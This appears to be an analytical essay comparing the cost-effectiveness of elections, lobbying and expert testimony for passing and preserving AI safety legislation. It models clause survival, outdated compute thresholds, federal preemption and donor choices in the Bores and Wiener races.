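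A lobbyist's connections lose value when the people she knows leave. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately dropped by 24% and stayed lower. The drop was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Their 2010 column on a draft of the study put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year, which implies previous annual revenue of nearly $900,000. Another draft of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found similar losses for former aides to House members only if the member had been senior or had sat on certain committees.

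The sudden drop is good evidence that clients were paying for access, because a lobbyist doesn't lose her knowledge of policy the day her senator leaves. But she kept about three quarters of her revenue. Some of that probably came from other contacts and some from expertise, and the study's headline figures don't show how much came from each.

In January 2027, 19 senators will leave their seats. A company that hired one of their former aides to work on AI policy may have paid for a connection that will last only a few more months. Lobbyists who know Republican committee chairs may also lose business when Democrats take over the committees, although the study measured the effect of departures from office, not of losing a chair.

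Lobbying can make a clause last longer after it becomes law. In an invented example, a clause has a 10% chance of repeal or serious weakening each year, and a lobbyist who watches for hostile amendments cuts that to 5%. The clause would then last 20 years on average instead of 10. At $50,000 a year, the group would spend $1 million over that time, or $100,000 for each extra year. If it stopped paying, the risk would return to 10%.

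### What remains of expert advice

A briefing's influence lasts as long as someone who heard it remembers it and still works on the subject. Legislative aides often stay only a few years, and when a member leaves, the office's staff must find other jobs. If a third of the aides who work on AI left each year, an aide would stay three years on average after a briefing. Experts who want to keep their influence therefore have to brief new staff as well.

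The content of advice can become outdated even faster. In 2024 Anthropic argued against detailed rules on the grounds that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. That argument weakens with each year of testing. A witness who testified about frontier models in 2023 was describing systems without Mythos's hacking abilities. Advice about how to gather information lasts longer. A recommendation that companies report serious incidents, for example, still makes sense when the kinds of incidents change.

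Advice lasts longest when it becomes legal wording that other legislators copy. The duty to report safety incidents in SB 1047, which was vetoed, reappeared in SB 53 and then spread to New York and Illinois. SB 53's definition of catastrophic harm also spread, to New York's final text and to Anthropic's draft federal bill. Legislators copy because ready-made wording saves work and companies prefer matching rules, so an expert's improvement to a definition in the first state, or mistake in it, may carry over to several others.

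Copying a clause into other states' laws also makes it more likely to survive somewhere. If a state has a 10% chance of repealing a clause each year, the clause has a 35% chance of surviving ten years there. If three such states have the clause and decide independently, the chance that at least one still has it after ten years is 72%. But copying doesn't protect the clause from a federal law that overrides all three states at once.

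### How AI laws go out of date

Congress has not yet overridden the state laws, but preemption is probably the largest single risk to them. It does not always end their provisions, because a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act can include its own versions. A safety group that cares about incident reporting can count that as survival if the federal version is as strong and someone enforces it.

Technical thresholds, such as the state laws' 10^26 computing operations, can fail without any legislator voting to change them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a given level of ability costs $100 million at the start, that better methods cut the computing it needs to a third each year, and that the price of computing falls by 30% a year.

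| Years after the law passes | Operations needed to match a model that needed 10^26 at the start | Cost of a training run with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $70 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $34 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $17 million |

The fixed threshold therefore becomes both too narrow and too broad. After three years, a company could use a twenty-seventh of the computing power to build a model as capable as those the legislators had worried about, and it would have no duties under the law if it trained nothing larger. Meanwhile, smaller companies could afford to cross the threshold.

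The $500 million revenue test solves part of the second problem by sparing smaller companies the heaviest duties. But it could miss a start-up that spends billions of its investors' money on a dangerous model before earning much. Inflation also lowers the real threshold. At 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

California's yearly review of its definitions will help keep them current, but the legislature still has to pass any update and may overlook a low-profile correction. Letting an agency change the numbers in the definitions would be faster, but the lobbying would then move to the agency, where fewer people would be watching.

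A law can also lose its enforcement money. Ragusa and Birkhead mention defunding as one way to undo a statute without repealing it. New York reduces that risk by charging large developers for the office that runs its scheme, and Illinois requires developers to pay for their own audits. These arrangements should survive a tight state budget better than an office that depends on a yearly appropriation. The fines are fixed in dollars, so they matter less as companies grow. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion.

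The survival model can combine these risks. If a state clause has a 15% chance each year of preemption, a 10% chance of becoming useless because its thresholds are out of date, and a 2% chance of repeal, its yearly survival rate is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.75.

| Risk removed | Average life of the clause |
|---|---|
| none | 4.0 years |
| repeal | 4.3 years |
| outdated thresholds | 6.0 years |
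| preemption | 8.5 years |

The numbers are guesses, but the risks would rank in the same order unless the guesses were badly wrong. A safety group that spent its whole budget trying to prevent repeal in California or Illinois would be addressing the smallest of these risks.

### Passing an imperfect law early or waiting for a better one

Freitas-Groff's results support acting early, because a proposal that fails may not get another chance for a long time. They also support caution, since a badly written law may last as long as a good one.

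Suppose a weak law passed now would do one unit of good a year and last ten years on average. Waiting two years might produce a law that does 1.5 units a year and lasts equally long. The weak law would do 10 units of good in total and the better one 15, so waiting is better only if the better law's chance of passing is above two thirds. If legislators could strengthen the weak law later, that chance would have to be higher still.

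Fast technical change makes waiting for a better law less attractive. Suppose AI changes so much that neither law matters after six years, and neither faces repeal before then. The weak law does six units of good. The better law also does six in the four years it has left, but only if it is certain to pass.

The strongest argument for waiting is that a weak law can prevent a better one. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject, and companies can point to the existing law as a reasonable standard, as OpenAI did with Illinois's law in Massachusetts. A law that requires the wrong precautions could also waste safety staff's time for years.

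The record so far gives this argument only limited support. A year after the veto of SB 1047, California passed a law with fewer duties, and that law did not stop Illinois from passing a stronger one. But California's law still has no audit requirement, and rising public concern about AI may have helped Illinois pass its law more than California's example did.

Requirements to report incidents and publish safety frameworks do fairly little harm if they turn out to be badly designed, and they produce the evidence that later legislators will need. Writing detailed technical standards into law early is riskier, because it may lock in methods that stop working.

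Some legislators would give an early law an expiry date. That would protect the public from a bad law, but supporters would have to win at every stage again to keep it, while opponents could let it lapse by doing nothing. If the law instead required a review and stayed in force unless legislators changed it, they would have a reason to revisit the thresholds without giving opponents that advantage.

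## The three routes on one scale

Neyman's and Dickens's estimates for New York's 12th district cover the cost of raising a candidate's chance of winning. Lobbying and testimony act on a clause directly, so a fair comparison has to include how the winner would affect that clause once in office.

### What one member gets enacted

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman give every member of Congress a score that reflects how many bills the member sponsors, how far each one gets and how substantial it is. The average in each chamber is 1. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, report these averages for the House of 2023–25:

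| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minority party | 0.55 |
| Majority party | 1.44 |
| Committee chairs | 2.47 |

The average member sponsored nearly 23 bills, but the House produced fewer than one law for every two members. Freshmen introduced fewer than 20 bills each, and fewer than one of those became law on average. Even committee chairs averaged 1.05 laws, the lowest figure since the data begin in 1973.

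These counts leave out text that becomes law inside someone else's bill. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored 59 bills, and none became law under its own number. But Congress put most of the language of 11 of them into other laws, mainly the annual defence bill. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, got ten bills into law this way while in the minority, and Senator Joni Ernst did the same with the AI ACCORD Act. *Legislation and perception changes in congressional bills*, by a former Senate aide, argues for the same reason that the share of a member's bills that become law is a poor measure of success.

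Party control matters most in committee. Volden and Wiseman found in *Who are the Most Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* that committees were three to five times as likely to hold hearings and votes on majority-party bills as on minority-party bills. New Democratic members will start with that advantage in January 2027. Volden told WRTV that a freshman whose bills get hearings and reach the floor is already doing very well.

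Two other findings help a donor choose candidates. Legislators who were effective in a professional state legislature tend to be effective in Congress, according to Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership*. This favours candidates such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who had each passed a frontier AI law. But primaries matter most in very safe seats, and members from those seats introduce fewer bills and score lower on effectiveness than members from moderately safe ones.

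### From a seat to a clause

With these figures, one can estimate what a clause costs through an election:

**cost per point for a clause = cost per point of winning ÷ (number of AI clauses the member carries × chance that each becomes law while the member serves × share of that chance the rival would not have supplied)**

If a clause has a chance p of passing in each two-year Congress and the member serves n terms, the chance that it passes at some point is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

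| Input | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one point of win probability | $85,000 | $317,000 | $3.2 million |
| AI clauses the member carries | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Chance per Congress that a clause becomes law | 8.4% | 4% | 2% |
| Terms served | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of passing while the member serves | 46% | 22% | 8% |
| Share the rival would not have supplied | 50% | 25% | 10% |
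| **Cost per point for one clause** | **$37,000** | **$1.2 million** | **$410 million** |

The first two win prices are Neyman's, for launch day and for April 2026. The third is for a super PAC and is ten times the April price, because Cox found that in Democratic primaries super PACs had about a tenth of the effect of campaigns that spent the same amount. The 2% chance is roughly half a law divided by 23 bills. The middle case is double that, to allow for text included in other laws, and 8.4% is Kang's average for energy policies. The terms match turnover in 2024, in an average election since 2010, and in 2026.

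The number of clauses and the rival's share are guesses that no study of turnout or advertising can narrow, and they account for much of the gap between the middle case and the others. The extreme columns are unlikely because they require every input to be wrong in the same direction, but a donor who is wrong about three of the five inputs could easily be off by a factor of 20.

### Neyman's chain to existential risk

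Neyman directly estimated how much a Bores win would reduce existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), rather than the chance of a particular clause. He multiplied four numbers to get a reduction of about 1 in 5,000. The low and high columns below are alternatives for comparison.

| Factor | Low | Neyman | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in risk between wise and unwise US government decisions on AI | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
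| Congress's share of the government's influence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Improvement in Congress's AI decisions with Bores there | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |
| Multiplier for his influence outside Congress | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Reduction in existential risk** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 5,000** | **1 in 500** |

All four of Neyman's numbers are guesses, and he listed them so that readers could replace them with their own. The 5 points depend entirely on your views about AI.

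The 2% is easier to check. Congress has 535 members, so an equal share of its influence is about 0.2%, and Neyman's figure for Bores is ten times that. The top scorer in the House of 2023–25, a committee chair, scored 6.8 times the average, and the best freshman scored 4.2 times the average. Bores could still have exceeded them on AI, because few other members specialise in it. But the 2% does not explicitly account for what Micah Lasher, who has similar views, would do in the same seat.

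The multiplier of 2 also requires strong assumptions. Neyman thought that Bores, if elected, had a 4% chance of later reaching the cabinet, a 2% chance of becoming a governor and a 0.2% chance of becoming president. For those offices alone to double his impact, each would have to matter about 16 times as much for AI as his House seat. Neyman also expected a victory to encourage other legislators to defy the industry, which could account for part of the doubling.

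At $85,000 per point of win probability, cutting existential risk by one in a million would cost $42,500 using Neyman's estimates, $8.5 million using the low estimates and $4,250 using the high ones.

### Lobbying and testimony on the same scale

The comparison below uses the same chance of passage and the same expected life for all three routes, because a clause faces the same risks once enacted, whichever route produced it. The lasting value of a seat therefore comes from the number of Congresses in which the member can try to pass a clause, not from how long the clause survives. The survival model gave an expected life of 8.5 years for a clause with no risk of preemption, which suits a federal law, and four years for a state clause. An expected life of 20 years corresponds to a 5% yearly risk of losing the clause.

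In the favourable case for lobbying, an organisation spends $200,000 drafting a clause nobody else would have proposed. In the middle case, the clause had a 75% chance of appearing anyway, and half of the organisation's drafts never find a sponsor, so the spending adds 0.5 points. The unfavourable case applies Kang's formula to lobbying for a clause that is already in a bill.

In the favourable case for testimony, $15,000 of comments on a draft raise the chance that the sponsor adopts the clause by 10 percentage points. In the middle case, comments and ten staff briefings cost $35,000 and raise it by 5 points. In the unfavourable case, a $1 million report raises it by 5 points for a single clause. These effects on the text are guesses, because the trials of expert advice measured co-sponsorship and research language instead.

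| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per Congress that a clause becomes law | 8.4% | 4% | 2% |
| Expected years in force | 20 | 8.5 | 4 |
| **Cost per point** | | | |
| Seat | $37,000 | $1.2 million | $410 million |
| Lobbying | $24,000 | $400,000 | $9 million |
| Testimony | $18,000 | $175,000 | $10 million |
| **Cost per point-year** | | | |
| Seat | $1,900 | $137,000 | $103 million |
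| Lobbying | $1,200 | $47,000 | $2.2 million |
| Testimony | $900 | $21,000 | $2.5 million |

In the middle case, testimony is the cheapest route, and a seat costs about seven times as much. But the ranges overlap so much, with a good seat costing far less than a badly aimed report, that this order is weak evidence for any particular decision.

### What changes the ranking

Each row below changes the middle case in one respect and gives the new cost per point for a clause.

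| Change | Seat | Lobbying | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $175,000 |
| The candidate is 20 points behind instead of tied | $7 million | $400,000 | $175,000 |
| A little-noticed race where a vote costs $100 instead of $700 | $167,000 | $400,000 | $175,000 |
| The rival would supply 95% of what the candidate would | $5.8 million | $400,000 | $175,000 |
| Opponents cancel half of the election money and a fifth of the lobbying | $2.3 million | $500,000 | at least $175,000 |
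| A bill with a 40% chance is already moving | $1.2 million | $40,000 | $17,500 |
| No bill exists and only one draft in ten finds a sponsor | $365,000 | $2 million | no text to advise on |
| Only laws passed in the next four years count | $3.2 million | $400,000 | $175,000 |

When a bill is already moving, advice on its text is by far the most cost-effective route. A candidate who wins in November usually takes office too late to help. When no legislator wants to take up the subject, winning a seat is the cheapest route, because the new member would account for most of the clause's chances (80% in that row). The FRONTIER Act's supporters are between these two cases, with a text and some sponsors but no live bill in the new Congress.

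New York's 12th district is not typical. In the third row, which uses Neyman's usual price for primaries with little media attention, a seat costs slightly less per point than good advice. A donor would need to find such a race before the other side did, and the candidates would have to differ on AI.

The last row depends on how fast AI changes. A member who serves 12 years has six chances to pass a clause, but the last few may come after the decisions that matter. Seats are worth much less to someone who expects the most important AI laws to pass before 2031.

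### How the routes depend on one another

The table lists the routes as separate purchases, but a clause needs all of them to some degree. Suppose a clause has a 50% chance of finding a committed sponsor, a 50% chance of having workable text, and a 20% chance of passing once it has both. Its overall chance is the product of these, 5%. Electing an ally who raises the chance of a sponsor to 60% adds one percentage point. If the chance of workable text were only 10%, the same victory would add 0.2 points.

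| Chance of workable text | Gain from raising the chance of a sponsor by 10 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 90% | 1.8 points |

Money therefore does the most good where it supplies whatever is missing. California had both a committed sponsor, Wiener, and advocates with a text. According to *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, Neyman's October 2025 post, the advocates who worked with Wiener said he understood the technical details and helped write the text himself. A sponsor like that gets more out of each hour of expert advice.

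Campaign money can also strengthen a relationship with a bill's sponsor. Neyman thought that legislators are less likely to take on another hard fight if the people who care about the issue don't support them afterwards. He estimated that a launch-day gift to Wiener was 75% as good as one to Bores, and attributed 11 of those 75 points to this effect, 58 to raising Wiener's chance of winning, and 6 to making Nancy Pelosi, who then held the seat, more likely to retire. Kalla and Broockman found that donors met more senior officials, which also suggests that money helps advocates get a hearing, though not that it wins them votes.

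The routes can also interfere with each other. Political donations are public, and Neyman warned that giving to a Democrat could keep someone out of a federal job under an administration that screens for loyalty. He thought a junior policy researcher who might want such a job should probably not give. A safety group that helps elect Democrats through such donations may lose some of the advisers it hoped to place in government.

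Attack advertising can also harm a group's standing as an adviser. In *The Flood*, Leicht criticises Americans for Responsible Innovation for running advertisements against Lori Trahan after she published the Great American AI Act. The advertisements attacked preemption and did not mention the bill's safety provisions. Leicht liked the draft, so he is not neutral, but he reasonably worries that legislators who want to try a new compromise on AI may decide it isn't worth being the next target.

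### How much money each route can use

Testimony is cheap per point, but only a little money can be usefully spent on it. If there were 20 serious AI bills a year, each with five clauses worth advising on, comments and briefings at $35,000 per clause would cost $3.5 million a year, less than a tenth of what Leading the Future spent in the 2026 cycle. Spending more would mean paying a second expert to give the same aide the same advice. Committees also hear few witnesses, and few people can explain both how frontier models are tested and how statutes are drafted.

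Lobbying can absorb more money. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) reports that eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. But the returns on spending for each clause diminish quickly, and lobbyists run out of legislators willing to sponsor their drafts.

Elections can absorb almost any amount of money, but only a limited amount at Neyman's price. Direct donations to a campaign, the most effective kind, are capped at $3,500 per person. When a reader of *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* suggested that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) give Bores $1 million, another replied that this would be illegal. A funder giving that much has to use a super PAC, whose dollars may do far less. Ordinary donors are therefore unusually valuable to a campaign, especially since charitable funds cannot support candidates.

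Suitable candidates are also scarce. Neyman first expected an opportunity as good as Bores to come along once every year or two. Wiener announced his campaign two days later, which Neyman called a coincidence.

These limits help explain why both camps spent so much on elections, although a seat costs more per point in the middle case. A group with $30 million can't spend it all on briefings, but it might still do better to leave some of the money unspent than to add it to a race like the one in New York's 12th district.

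### Where donors disagree

In December 2025 Neyman ranked the Bores campaign first and Wiener's second among all the options he had studied. He estimated that giving to Bores was worth about 25 times as much as giving to a standard AI safety charity, or 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. He expected gifts after the end of the month to be worth little more than half as much. By April, the cost of a point had tripled from $105,000 to about $317,000. If nothing else had changed, the two multiples would have fallen to about 8 and 3. Neyman still thought donating to Bores was the best option, partly because he had come to value a victory more.

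The comparison with funding careers in AI governance was closer. In October, Neyman estimated that $8.5 million, his implied price for a full win, would create about ten such careers. He thought having Bores in Congress was substantially better than ten ordinary careers, though perhaps less than ten times as good. At the April price, the same win would have cost as much as creating 37 careers. A donor who valued Bores at 30 careers should have given to him in October and to a training programme in April.

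Leicht rejects the focus on contested races. He argues that a group should first get politicians of every kind to care about AI safety, and that spending beyond that point mostly creates conflict. Opponents can raise money against a small, easily recognised cluster of safety groups, and can cancel its spending with a fraction of the funds. He wants many separate organisations that can each speak to a different part of either party. He warns that building them takes time, because people in Washington distrust newcomers who spend freely. His argument relies on observation more than data, but it fits Cox's finding that opposing spending largely cancels out.

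*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* offers another rival ranking, with persuading officials above both elections and research. It describes four levels of commitment, from a policymaker who knows that serious people see a problem to one who will push for safety at some personal sacrifice. On this view, money is best spent moving policymakers up these levels. The two trials of legislative briefings in the same state suggest that this is hard for someone representing a client and much easier for someone legislators already trust.

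Donors also dispute what the losing campaign for Bores achieved. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to Encode AI, because it showed how much money the safety side could raise. In the same article, Nathan Calvin said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. But Neyman's contacts in Washington had told him in April that the group's strategy of frightening officials was working, and Leicht reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI. Carson and Calvin had an interest in calling the outcome a success. If Leicht is right, both camps' spending made other members less willing to sponsor AI bills. The seat calculation should include this effect, but none of the estimates do.

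Wiener is a better test of the seat chain. San Francisco's voters elected him in November 2026 over Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He enters a House his party controls and already has two AI bills on his record. Neyman was less sure that Wiener would put AI first, since he also works on housing. Counting the AI clauses he sponsors by 2029, and the ones that get hearings, will show which column of the seat table is closest.

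### The objection to buying influence where few people vote

In all of these calculations low turnout is an opportunity, but many people would call it a problem. Only 9.4% of voting-age Americans voted in the primaries that settled safe House seats in 2026. An outside group that changes a few thousand of those votes helps choose someone who makes law for the whole country, and most of its donors can't vote in the district. In New York's 12th district the donors also had commercial stakes. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that investors in OpenAI helped finance the attacks on Bores and that Chris Larsen, who paid for some of Bores's defence, invests in Anthropic.

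Two points limit this objection but don't answer it. The first is that voters still decide. UC Irvine's *How money actually works in American elections* (2026) notes that Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary despite a major financial disadvantage, in a race that drew more outside spending than any previous Democratic congressional primary. The second is that advertising can inform people, since many voters know little about the candidates. But money can influence who runs and what candidates say without winning every race, and voters can't learn why an AI group paid for an advertisement from one that never mentions AI.

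Both camps also argue that restraint would only help the other side. Cox's model supports this, because a party that unilaterally gave up its super PACs would lose votes. The argument explains why neither side stops, but it would also justify almost any amount of spending.

Leicht acknowledges that his advice is open to the charge of elitism. He says he would rather work on campaign finance reform, but expects AI employees' money to enter politics regardless. He thinks spreading the money across many groups and both parties does less damage than concentrating it in a few races. That might reduce the conflict, but it would also bring AI money into more primaries, where fewer reporters would be watching.

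Disclosing donors would help voters judge the advertisements. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues for more disclosure by the safety side, whose nonprofits don't have to name their donors. It also describes disclosure gaps on the industry side. Perplexity, an AI company and government contractor that is not allowed to spend on elections, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a separate entity. Greg Brockman and his wife donate personally, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms.

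The objection is weaker for testimony, because hearings are public and opponents can answer what a witness says. Lobbying falls in between, because federal reports show who paid but not what the lobbyist asked for.

Higher turnout would address the problem more directly than restraint by either camp, because each point of the vote would cost more for any spender. States could help raise turnout by holding all their primaries on the same day.
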